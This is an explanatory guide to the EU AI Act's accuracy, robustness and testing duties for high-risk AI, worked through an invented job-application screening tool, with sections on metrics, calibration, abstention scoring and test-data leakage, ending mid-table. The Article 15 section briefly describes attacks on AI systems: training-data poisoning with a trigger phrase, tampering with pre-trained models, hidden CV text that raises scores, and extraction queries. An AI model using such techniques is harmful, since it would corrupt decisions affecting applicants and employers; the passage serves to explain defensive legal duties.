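# Adversarial testing and performance validation of high-risk AI systems

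## What high-risk AI systems must show before they are sold or used

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules begin to apply in stages. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes only transparency duties on some others. Between these are high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell and organisations may use only under strict conditions, because they can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Among other things, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust (it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs, parts or surroundings are faulty or change) and secure against attack, and the company behind it must test it before release. The Act is fairly specific about the duty to test, but it sets no numerical level of performance that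 a system must reach.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first is under product law, and it has two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act (those on medical devices and toys, for example), or a safety component of such a product, and that product must need a check by an outside body before sale. A safety component is a part that serves to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or whose failure would create such danger.

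The other way runs through a list of uses in Annex III. In the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, a copy that this non-profit organisation keeps online, the uses fall into eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising their emotions
- critical infrastructure, where the AI is a safety component in road traffic, digital networks, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
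- education, including admissions, grading and the monitoring of exams
- employment, from job advertisements and recruitment to promotion and dismissal
- essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement, for instance judging the reliability of evidence
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

An invented tool that screens job applications will serve as a running example. A software company builds it and sells it to employers. The tool compares each application with the job description and scores it from 0 to 100. Applications above a cut-off go on a shortlist, which recruiters read. Recruiters can also add applicants who scored below the cut-off, if they choose to look at those applications.

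This tool is high-risk under the employment heading, point 4(a). The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies a nearly identical product as high-risk because its scores are the main input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override it. Small changes in function would change the classification. Software that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database is exempt, since the Commission treats that as a narrow procedural task. Software that helps candidates polish their own CVs is not on the high-risk list. All three could run on the same language model, so the classification depends on how the output affects an applicant's chances and hardly at all on the technology.

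The software company is the provider, the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider has most of the design and testing duties. An employer that built such a tool for its own recruiters, under its own name, would be both provider and deployer.

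The provider also writes down the intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions for which it offers the system. The company might specify office jobs and applications in English. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a narrower purpose gives the provider less to prove. But providers must also consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee, such as an employer using an office-jobs tool on warehouse applicants.

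### Why a hiring tool falls under product-safety law

The Act follows the New Legislative Framework, which the EU has long used for physical goods. The legislation sets out essential requirements in general terms. Before selling a product, the maker shows that it meets them through a procedure called conformity assessment, which for some products involves an independent body. Standards supply the technical detail, and a provider that follows an officially cited "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

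Toys and medical devices already had such laws. Legislators added another because they thought AI brings risks of its own, and a recital of the 2026 amendment to the Act lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency among them. Companies already have a commercial reason to avoid inaccuracy, because a tool that does not work should not sell. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) cites the impact assessment in which the Commission accepts that companies have to make sure their products work anyway, but justifies the legal requirement as a way to make substandard operators improve. The screening tool poses a further problem because the employer buys it, while a rejected applicant suffers the consequences of an error and has no say in the purchase.

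The product-safety model also shapes how a provider spends its time. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, its core requirements for high-risk systems, into 87 separate obligations. Four raters classified 27 of them as dealing directly with a risk specific to AI, 40 as requiring a process and 20 as requiring a document. The raters were all AI engineers or researchers from the same institution, and they agreed least about which obligations were AI-specific, so the exact split is uncertain. The counts also don't measure how much time each obligation takes. Still, so many of the obligations concern processes and documents that a good test score alone will not satisfy the Act.

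### When the duties begin

Providers were originally to meet these requirements from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed both dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the screening tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. According to the recitals, the dates were postponed because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were behind schedule.

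Legislators did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, the two that matter most for testing. They did move AI in machines under the EU's machinery regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. For example, if the software company sells its first copy of the screening tool in November 2027, it can still sell the identical tool in 2029 without the testing that a rival tool launched in January 2028 would need. This gives providers a fairly strong incentive to launch before the date and delay redesigns. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030,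 even if the design has not changed.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Providers must design high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, according to paragraph 1 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

The Act does not define accuracy, robustness, "consistently" or "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues note that "lifecycle" could mean the years in which a system is in use, or everything from first design to retirement. For consistency, they point to a statistical reading from machine-learning research, low variance in a metric over time, and concede that the tolerable amount of variance depends on context. If the screening tool sorted 92% of applications correctly in spring and 78% in autumn, when new graduates apply, its yearly average might look fine,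 but few people would call its performance consistent.

Paragraph 2 is addressed to the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement. It puts no duty on providers.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the deployer's instructions for use. The provider chooses the metrics. In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all predictions that are correct, but Nolte and colleagues read the Act as using the word for good performance in general, which different metrics can measure. From the Act's rules on technical documentation, they also conclude that providers should measure accuracy both for the intended purpose as a whole and for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. The choice of metric also affects robustness results, because testers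 commonly measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on disturbed data. The same system can therefore appear more robust under one metric than under another, which gives providers a motive to choose the metric that makes their system look better.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, particularly where people or other systems interact with it. The screening tool, for example, might receive a scanned CV with garbled characters, or the wrong job description from an employer's database. Backup and fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve robustness. If the tool cannot read a file, it could pass the application to a person instead of scoring it zero.

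The same paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs shape its later inputs. Suppose the screening tool keeps learning from records of who was hired. Hardly anyone below the cut-off gets hired, so if the tool wrongly marks down career-changers, the new records will contain few successful career-changers, and learning from those records will reinforce the error. Strictly, this rule does not cover a model that stays fixed after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that its provider may still have to deal with feedback under paragraph 1, because applicants and employers adapt to a fixed model too, which can make it less accurate over time.

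Paragraph 5 turns to deliberate interference. Systems must be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. The paragraph names the main attacks on AI, and each has a plausible version in hiring:

- Data poisoning is tampering with the training data. An attacker slips in fake past applications, all labelled as excellent hires and all containing the same odd phrase.
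- Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component, such as a language model that the software company downloaded and built on.
- Adversarial examples, also called model evasion, are inputs designed to cause a mistake. An applicant adds text that a recruiter will not notice but that raises the score.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information. Someone queries the tool repeatedly to learn about the people in its training data, or to copy the model.

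The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no settled technical meaning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as flaws that make the other weaknesses exploitable.

Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to manipulated inputs. Article 15 treats that resistance as part of cybersecurity and uses "robustness" to mean resistance to accidental problems. An engineer's "robustness report" may therefore address the cybersecurity requirements in paragraph 5 but not the robustness requirements in paragraph 4.

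The strength of the duty also varies. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents and simply "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for accidents is slightly stricter, since a provider has more control over its own errors than over attackers. The wording supports them, but the practical difference is probably small. Under Article 8 (European Commission, *Article 8*), each of these requirements is judged in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under Article 9, the remaining risk must be acceptable, so providers do not have to make accidents or attacks impossible.

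The five paragraphs of Article 15 contain no percentage, error rate, minimum sample or named test. This is defensible, because an error rate that is tolerable in a first sift of job applications could be disastrous in a device that looks for tumours, and any figure written into law in 2024 would have become outdated. Schnitzer and colleagues read this as the usual approach in EU product law, which leaves the specifics to standards, and they observe that Article 15 is more concrete about attacks than about accuracy or robustness. As a result, two companies with near-identical screening tools can pick different metrics and levels, and each can argue that its own are appropriate.

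### The duty to test

Article 9, on risk management, adds testing duties that Article 15 lacks. Under paragraphs 6 to 8, as published on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems to find the most suitable measures against risk. The testing must ensure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose and comply with the Act's requirements. Providers must test at suitable points during development and, in every case, before the system goes on the market or into service. They may also test in real-world conditions, subject to separate rules.

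Paragraph 8 of Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. "Prior defined" means that the provider fixes the pass mark, or acceptance criterion, before it sees the result. Otherwise a company could find that the screening tool shortlists 81% of suitable applicants and then set the threshold at 80%. The thresholds are "probabilistic" because such systems will make mistakes, so the criterion concerns how often. For example, a provider might require that at least 85% of suitable applicants reach the shortlist, with enough test cases to support that figure at 95% confidence. These numbers are invented because Article 9 gives none. The provider chooses the threshold and must be able to defend it.

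### Verification, validation and attack

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which also shows that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The screening tool could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification defines a "suitable" applicant as one whom recruiters invited in the past, and requires the tool to find 85% of them. If the tool finds 88%, it passes verification. But if past recruiters routinely overlooked people with foreign degrees, the requirement was a poor one, and the tool meets it by overlooking those people too.

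The Act does not define "validation" or "verification", although Article 9(6) contains both ideas, since performance for the intended purpose is close to validation and compliance with the requirements is close to verification. Article 3 does define "validation data", but in the machine-learning sense of data for tuning a model during development. Data for an independent check before release are "testing data". A supplier who reports that a model "has been validated" may therefore mean only that someone tuned it, so buyers should ask what the supplier means.

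Performance testing and adversarial testing differ in how testers choose inputs. In performance testing, they use cases that represent normal use and count how often the system gets them right. In adversarial testing, they deliberately look for inputs that make the system fail or leak information. A tool that handles 95% of ordinary job applications correctly may still give top marks to any CV with the right hidden sentence, and a sample of ordinary applications might not include such a CV. Article 15 does not mention adversarial testing by name. But testing under Article 9 has to ensure compliance with all the requirements, including resilience to attack, and it is difficult to see how a provider could show that resilience without attacking the system.

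Any single test covers one version of a system, on one set of data, at one time. Quality assurance is the ongoing process around the tests, and Article 9 similarly requires risk management to be documented and continuous over the whole lifecycle. Suppose the screening tool scores 81% on its first run and misses the 85% mark. The engineers keep adjusting it and rerunning it on the same applications, and the fifth run gives 86%. A report of the fifth run alone looks like a clean pass. With records of all five, a reviewer can see that the team has tuned the tool to those applications, and can ask for a sixth run on new ones.

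## Turning "appropriate accuracy" into measures and pass marks

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, so each provider has to set its own acceptance criteria. Its technical documentation must also list the measures of accuracy and justify them for the system in question.

### From a purpose to a pass mark

Choosing measures and pass marks starts with listing the possible errors and the people they harm. Two errors matter most for the screening tool. If the tool rejects a qualified applicant (a false negative), that person loses a chance at a job, and usually nobody finds out, because recruiters rarely look below the cut-off. If it shortlists an unqualified applicant (a false positive), a recruiter wastes a few minutes reading the application. Smaller errors include misreading a date or ranking a good applicant so low on the shortlist that the recruiter stops reading before reaching them.

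Before counting any of these, the provider has to decide who is "qualified", because every measure below compares the tool with someone's judgement on that question. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to write 488 questions for developers of such systems. Several cover how the developer chose the target labels, who the annotators were, and whether they brought a variety of perspectives. Suppose recruiters from several employers have read all the test applications and agreed on a label for each.

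Next, the provider picks a measure for each serious error and sets a limit. In a hypothetical trial, recruiters who read every application themselves picked out 83% of the qualified people. The provider wants the tool to do slightly better, so it requires the tool to shortlist at least 85% of qualified applicants. The other limit depends on how many applications recruiters have time to read, which is 3,400 out of 10,000. The provider expects about 1,800 of those to come from qualified people, which leaves room for 1,600 of the 8,000 unqualified applicants. The tool must therefore reject at least 80% of the unqualified applicants.

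The provider writes all this down, with the reasons, before running the test. A reviewer can do little with "85%" alone, but with the reasons can ask whether the recruiters in the trial were in a hurry, in which case 83% was too easy a benchmark.

### What the common measures count

Suppose 10,000 people apply for office administrator jobs and 2,000 of them are qualified. The tool shortlists 90% of the qualified applicants and rejects 85% of the others. That makes 1,800 true positives (TP), 200 false negatives (FN), 1,200 false positives (FP) and 6,800 true negatives (TN).

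Suppose another 10,000 people apply for jobs as tax specialists, and only 500 are qualified. The tool is as good as before at recognising both qualified and unqualified applicants, so it produces 450 true positives, 50 false negatives, 1,425 false positives and 8,075 true negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Administrators (2,000 qualified) | Tax specialists (500 qualified) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
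| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all applicants | 86% | 85% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 24% |
| Accuracy of rejecting everyone | unqualified / all applicants | 80% | 95% |

The tool's accuracy looks respectable for both jobs, but a program that rejected everyone would score ten points higher on the tax jobs. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so when few applicants are qualified, the score mostly reflects the easy rejections. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with a medical example of the same problem, a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

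Sensitivity doesn't count false positives, so a tool that shortlisted everyone would score 100%. Specificity doesn't count false negatives, so a tool that rejected everyone would also score 100%. Precision also leaves out the qualified people the tool missed. If the tool shortlisted only the ten most obviously suitable administrators, its precision would be 100%, even though it had rejected 1,990 qualified people.

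Precision also depends heavily on the share of applicants who are qualified. It falls from 60% to 24% between the two jobs although the tool is the same. A precision figure from one pool of applicants is therefore a poor guide to precision in another, unless the provider also gives the share who were qualified. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same here only because the example assumes that qualified tax specialists are as easy to recognise as qualified administrators, which may not hold in practice.

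Providers often merge measures into a single number. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), and for the administrators it is 0.72. A tool with 90% precision and 60% sensitivity would also score 0.72, though it would miss 800 qualified people instead of 200. A weighted version lets the developer favour one component, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the weight acts non-linearly, so it is hard for an outsider to tell what the developer prioritised. They therefore lean towards reporting the components separately. The developer still has to prioritise, but does so openly by setting a stricter limit for one measure than for another.

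A model's accuracy score also depends on whether the test counts single answers or whole documents. One test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has models answer 15 questions about each of 1,500 documents, including résumés, and counts a document as correct only if all 15 answers are right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model gets each answer right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets only 46% of documents fully right. A salesperson could truthfully quote either figure and would probably choose the higher one.

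### Ranking and calibration

The measures so far take the cut-off as given. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, covers all possible cut-offs at once. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient, and the area beneath it has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(a random qualified applicant outscores a random unqualified one) + ½ P(they tie)

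An AUC of 1 means the tool ranks every qualified applicant above every unqualified one, and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve. AUC is useful for comparing two models before anyone has chosen a cut-off. But it averages in cut-offs that no employer would use, so two tools with equal AUC can differ a lot at the cut-off an employer does use. AUC also doesn't depend on the share of applicants who are qualified, so it would be identical for the administrators and the tax specialists, even though three in four people on the tax shortlist are unqualified.

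AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the tool halved every score, its AUC would stay the same. Calibration concerns the numbers themselves: among applicants with a score of 70, are about 70% really qualified? To measure this, testers usually sort applicants into bands by score and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |qᵦ − sᵦ|

nᵦ is the number of applicants in band b, N is the total number of applicants, qᵦ is the share of the band who are qualified, and sᵦ is the band's average score as a fraction. If a band contains 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, with an average score of 70 and 500 qualified applicants, it adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the error.

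*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists calibration as the only test of accuracy and uncertainty in its catalogue of checks for the Act. Calibration is an odd choice on its own, because a tool can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing among applicants. Since 20% of administrator applicants are qualified, a tool that gave every one of them a score of 20 would have a calibration error of zero. Errors can also cancel within a score band. If the tool scores applicants with foreign degrees too low and everyone else slightly too high, the band's average may look fine, which is one reason to check groups separately.

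Good calibration doesn't reliably carry over from one group to another either. Suppose the scores are accurate for the administrators, and the tool gives the same scores to similar-looking tax applicants. Qualified people are much rarer among the tax applicants, so one who scores 20 has about a 5% chance of being qualified.

### What a cut-off says about the cost of errors

With calibrated scores, the cut-off follows from the relative cost of the two errors. Let M be the cost of missing a qualified applicant and F the cost of shortlisting an unqualified one. If someone has probability p of being qualified, shortlisting that person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and rejecting them has an expected cost of p × M. Shortlisting is cheaper when

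p > F / (F + M)

If missing a qualified applicant is as bad as shortlisting an unqualified one, the cut-off is 50. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20. The 4-to-1 ratio therefore requires the tool to shortlist applicants with as little as a one-in-five chance of being qualified, which may look lax to a recruiter.

No test can determine the weighting factor of 4. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a similar factor for melanoma and object that using one presupposes that people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists deny. The stakes are lower in hiring, but using the factor still means weighing one person's career against another person's working hours.

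The objection has some force, but any cut-off t on calibrated scores implies a ratio, M/F = (1 − t)/t, whether or not the provider states one. A provider that keeps the software's default cut-off of 50 has treated a lost job opportunity as no worse than a wasted reading, even if nobody meant to. Someone who rejects the trade-off can instead set a floor, such as the 85% minimum for sensitivity. No saving in recruiters' time can compensate for falling below it.

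### Letting the system decline to answer

So far the tool has had to accept or reject everyone. Many systems can also abstain, and their score then depends on how the tester counts abstentions. Under plain accuracy, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, so a system scores highest by guessing whenever it is unsure.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, reports three numbers to deal with this. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives refusals zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the weights at launch as +1, −1 and 0. With those weights, a model gains on average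 by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points, that chance would need to be above 75%.

Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy, but their hallucination rates and net scores can differ. If the first guesses wrongly on the remaining 40, its hallucination rate is 100% and its net score is 20. If the second gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 25% and its net score is 50.

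Real leading models differ by about this much. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, because it also had the highest accuracy, 79%. Those two figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, so it too was guessing on more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

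A low hallucination rate can also come from knowing little and admitting it. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. But better restraint need not cost any knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. (The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised set of questions, so it doesn't show that the newer model is worse.)

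These rates don't apply to the screening tool, because the test measures recall of facts and the tool reads documents it is given. But a tool built on a language model could also guess when a job requires a licence and the CV doesn't mention one, so the provider should measure how often it does.

Someone also has to decide how much credit a system should get for not guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and non-hallucination 5% in its overall index of model capability, so a one-point gain in accuracy counts as much as a two-point reduction in guessing. That may be reasonable for a general ranking, but a hospital would probably want a different weighting.

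For the screening tool, abstaining means sending an application to a recruiter for a quick check. Suppose a check is 0.4 times as bad as a false positive and always gives the right answer, and a missed applicant is still four times as bad as a false positive. Then the best policy is to reject applications scoring below 10, shortlist those above 60 and refer the rest.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 administrator applications fall in that band, and the tool would get 800 of them wrong if it had to decide them. That leaves 600 of its 1,400 total errors among the 8,000 applications it still decides. Its accuracy on those is 92.5%, up from 86%, even though the model has not improved. If recruiters do no better than the tool on the referred cases, overall accuracy is still 86%. If they get 90% of them right, it rises to 92%. An accuracy figure for a system that can abstain therefore means little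 without the share of cases it decided.

Another way to score such systems is to reward well-judged confidence directly. For models that choose from fixed options, Artificial Analysis uses the formula 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 99.5 points and a wrong one 9.5. At 50% confidence, they earn 87.5 and 37.5, so claiming 90% instead of 50% gains 12 points if the answer is right and loses 28 if it is wrong. The formula amounts to the average payoff over every possible threshold for answering or passing the question on. That suits a public ranking, because the consequences of a wrong answer or a passed-on question vary among its readers. A provider that has already argued for a threshold of 20 should judge its tool at that threshold.

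### Who decides what is appropriate?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices involved in measuring a system's accuracy and deciding whether it is sufficient: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data and method to use, and where to set the pass mark. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is partly technical and partly a judgement about which harms are acceptable. For example, a developer who can't balance the test data for sex, age and ethnicity all at once has to decide which matters most.

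The Act leaves these judgements largely to providers and doesn't say what a good justification looks like. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standards to focus on procedure, because standards bodies tend to avoid moral questions and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, but wants them to require providers to show that their choices are appropriate.

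Work on a separate European standard for accuracy began only in August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a document that is "not specific to any particular sector", so it probably won't contain a pass mark for hiring tools.

### The case for fixed minimums

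A numerical minimum in the rules would be fairly easy for authorities to check and would give small companies a clear target. At present, the provider sets the accuracy criterion, runs the tests and usually judges the results. To challenge that criterion, an authority has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it, often with less access and expertise than the provider has. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues concede that the open wording leaves room for misguided choices that may harm people, but they still conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work".

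The two jobs in the example support them, at least for the most familiar measures. A legal minimum of 90% accuracy would fail the tool for both jobs, yet it would pass a program that rejected every tax specialist. A minimum of 50% precision would pass the tool for administrators but fail it for tax specialists.

Minimums for sensitivity and specificity would work better, because a shortage of qualified people doesn't by itself change either measure. But the right balance between them depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which differs greatly between sorting CVs and sorting emergency calls. A fixed minimum also requires fixed test data, because a provider that tests only on clear-cut applications will reach 85% much more easily than one that includes confusing ones.

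The claim that a minimum accuracy figure "cannot work" seems right for a single figure across the whole Act, but too strong for a narrow task. A minimum for one use would be workable, and would stop the worst systems, if authorities defined that use closely, agreed on the labels and kept a shared set of test cases. The obstacle is that doing this for the many uses on the high-risk list would take considerable work and agreement.

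One modest minimum standard could apply in every sector. Using the weights the provider has declared for each type of error, the system should beat trivial alternatives such as rejecting everyone. On the tax jobs, the tool misses 50 qualified people and shortlists 1,425 unqualified ones, while rejecting everyone misses all 500 qualified people. The tool therefore avoids 450 misses but adds 1,425 false positives, so it is worth having only if a miss is at least 3.2 times as bad as a false positive. With the provider's ratio of 4, it passes by a small margin. With equal weights, rejecting every application unread would be better than using the tool, which is absurd for hiring and suggests that equal weights were the wrong assumption.

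### Measuring the tool or the people who use it

A natural benchmark is the performance of the person who did the job before. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with the average human or the best one, and answer that it depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor might be acceptable at a lower level of performance.

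Recruiters read the screening tool's shortlist and make the decision. Suppose they keep 90% of the qualified administrators on it and remove 80% of the unqualified ones. That leaves 1,620 of the 1,800 qualified people and 240 of the 1,200 others. Precision rises from 60% to 87%, and accuracy from 86% to 94%. But the share of qualified applicants found falls from 90% to 81%, because recruiters can remove people from the shortlist much more easily than they can add back someone they never see.

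In the provider's trial, recruiters working without the tool found 83% of the qualified applicants. The tool scores 90%, above its required minimum of 85%, but the employer still ends up with slightly fewer qualified applicants than before. In exchange, recruiters read 3,000 applications instead of 10,000. An employer might happily accept that, but the provider missed the loss because it originally compared the tool alone with a complete human process.

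The provider therefore has to test both the tool alone and recruiters using it. The first test is needed because Article 15 applies to the system and the provider can't control how carefully each employer's recruiters read. The second is needed because the tool's intended purpose includes the recruiters' part in the decision. The figures above are based on the assumption that recruiters judge each application independently. If a high score makes them less critical, they will remove fewer of the tool's mistakes. Measuring that effect requires a trial in which some recruiters see the scores and others don't. Punzi and colleagues leave the final decision with recruiters for accountability and ask providers what information recruiters get to help them spot errors, but they offer no measurements of how many errors recruiters catch.

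## Test data and the statistics of a validation result

The provider can test the screening tool only on applications it already has, but the 85% pass mark concerns people who will apply later. A score on old applications is good evidence about later ones only if the old applications resemble those employers will receive and were not used to develop the tool. Even then, the score from a small test can differ widely from the tool's true performance by chance.

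### What the test data should contain

Paragraph 3 of *Article 10*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will assess. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, to the extent that the intended purpose requires it. A provider may combine several datasets to meet these requirements, which apply even to a system with no trained model, such as hand-written scoring rules. Article 10 gives no sample size and doesn't define "sufficiently representative".

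Suppose the company sells its tool across the EU for office jobs, but tests it only on applications to three software firms in Dublin. Few of those applicants will have written their CVs in a second language, and hardly any will have applied to a town hall or an insurance company. A good score would support few claims about how the tool performs outside Dublin software firms. Test data can be representative without matching the real proportions. If one applicant in ten has a foreign degree, the company can collect extra applications from this group and give each one less weight in the overall score, as long as it knows the group's real share.

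The labels matter as much as the applications. A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes labels among the data that should be free of errors, and even a small error rate can greatly distort measured sensitivity. Suppose the tool actually finds 90% of qualified administrators and rejects 85% of the others, but the recruiters who labelled the test data got one label in twenty wrong at random. Of 10,000 applicants, 2,000 are qualified. The recruiters label 1,900 of them correctly and also mark 400 unqualified people as qualified. The tool shortlists 1,710 of the first group and 60 of the second, so its measured sensitivity is 1,770 out of 2,300, or 77%, and it fails a test it should have passed comfortably. Among the tax specialists, of whom only 5% are qualified, the measured figure would be 52.5%.

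Random labelling errors make a good tool score lower than it should. If the recruiters and the tool share a prejudice, such as the one against foreign degrees, the tool's biased decisions will match the labels and its score will be too high. Having two recruiters label each application independently would expose random errors but not a prejudice that both of them hold.

### Keeping people, employers and dates apart

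The simplest way to get test data is to set aside a random part of the collection before training. This method is unreliable when cases are related. Someone who applied for six jobs may have four near-identical CVs in the training data and two in the test data, and the tool can do well on those two because it was trained on near-copies of them.

Researchers have measured this effect in medical data, where patients often contribute several recordings or scans. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) used 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The model's AUC was 0.892 when the recordings were split at random, so that one person's recordings could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.780 when each person's recordings were kept together. In a second dataset, with about 140 recordings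 from each of 42 patients, the model explained about 10% of the variation in symptom severity under the random split. Under the split by person, its predictions were worse than always predicting the average severity.

The voice dataset includes only eight healthy people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but larger effects have been reported. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites work by Yağış and colleagues, who found that dividing slices of brain scans at random inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets, because neighbouring slices of one brain are nearly identical.

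A tool can also learn the habits of one employer's recruiters, and a random split will then raise its score because the same employers appear in both the training and test data. To find out how the tool performs for new customers, the provider has to keep some employers out of the training data entirely. A random split also lets the tool learn from applications written after those in the test set, which will never happen in use.

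Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared random splits with chronological ones, using the same amount of training data for each. Across 14 datasets with genuine dates, the random split raised AUC by 0.023 on average, but only 57% of the datasets showed any rise. There was no rise in 92 exchange-rate datasets, which served as a control because past prices should not predict future ones. A chronological split therefore matters when the patterns a model learns change over time. This is probably true of job applications, since new software skills and AI-written cover letters keep appearing.

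Each separation leaves less data for training and testing, so the provider may have to choose which ones to use. A split by date suits a claim about how the system will perform for existing customers next year, but a split by employer is needed for a claim about new customers.

### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage occurs whenever information from the test data reaches the model or influences the decisions of the people building it. Roth cites a running survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had listed 648 affected papers in 30 scientific fields by mid-2024.

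Some kinds of leakage do much more harm than others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran the same analysis with and without each of five leaks on eight fairly small datasets, for 600 paired comparisons. Roth did the same for a longer list of leaks on up to 2,047 datasets.

| Leak | How it could happen with the screening tool | Average rise in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling numbers or filling gaps using all the data | Computing average years of experience from training and test applications together | About zero in both studies |
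| Encoding categories by outcome | Replacing each university's name with the share of its applicants who were qualified, test applicants included | 0.024 for Sharma, 0.021 for Roth |
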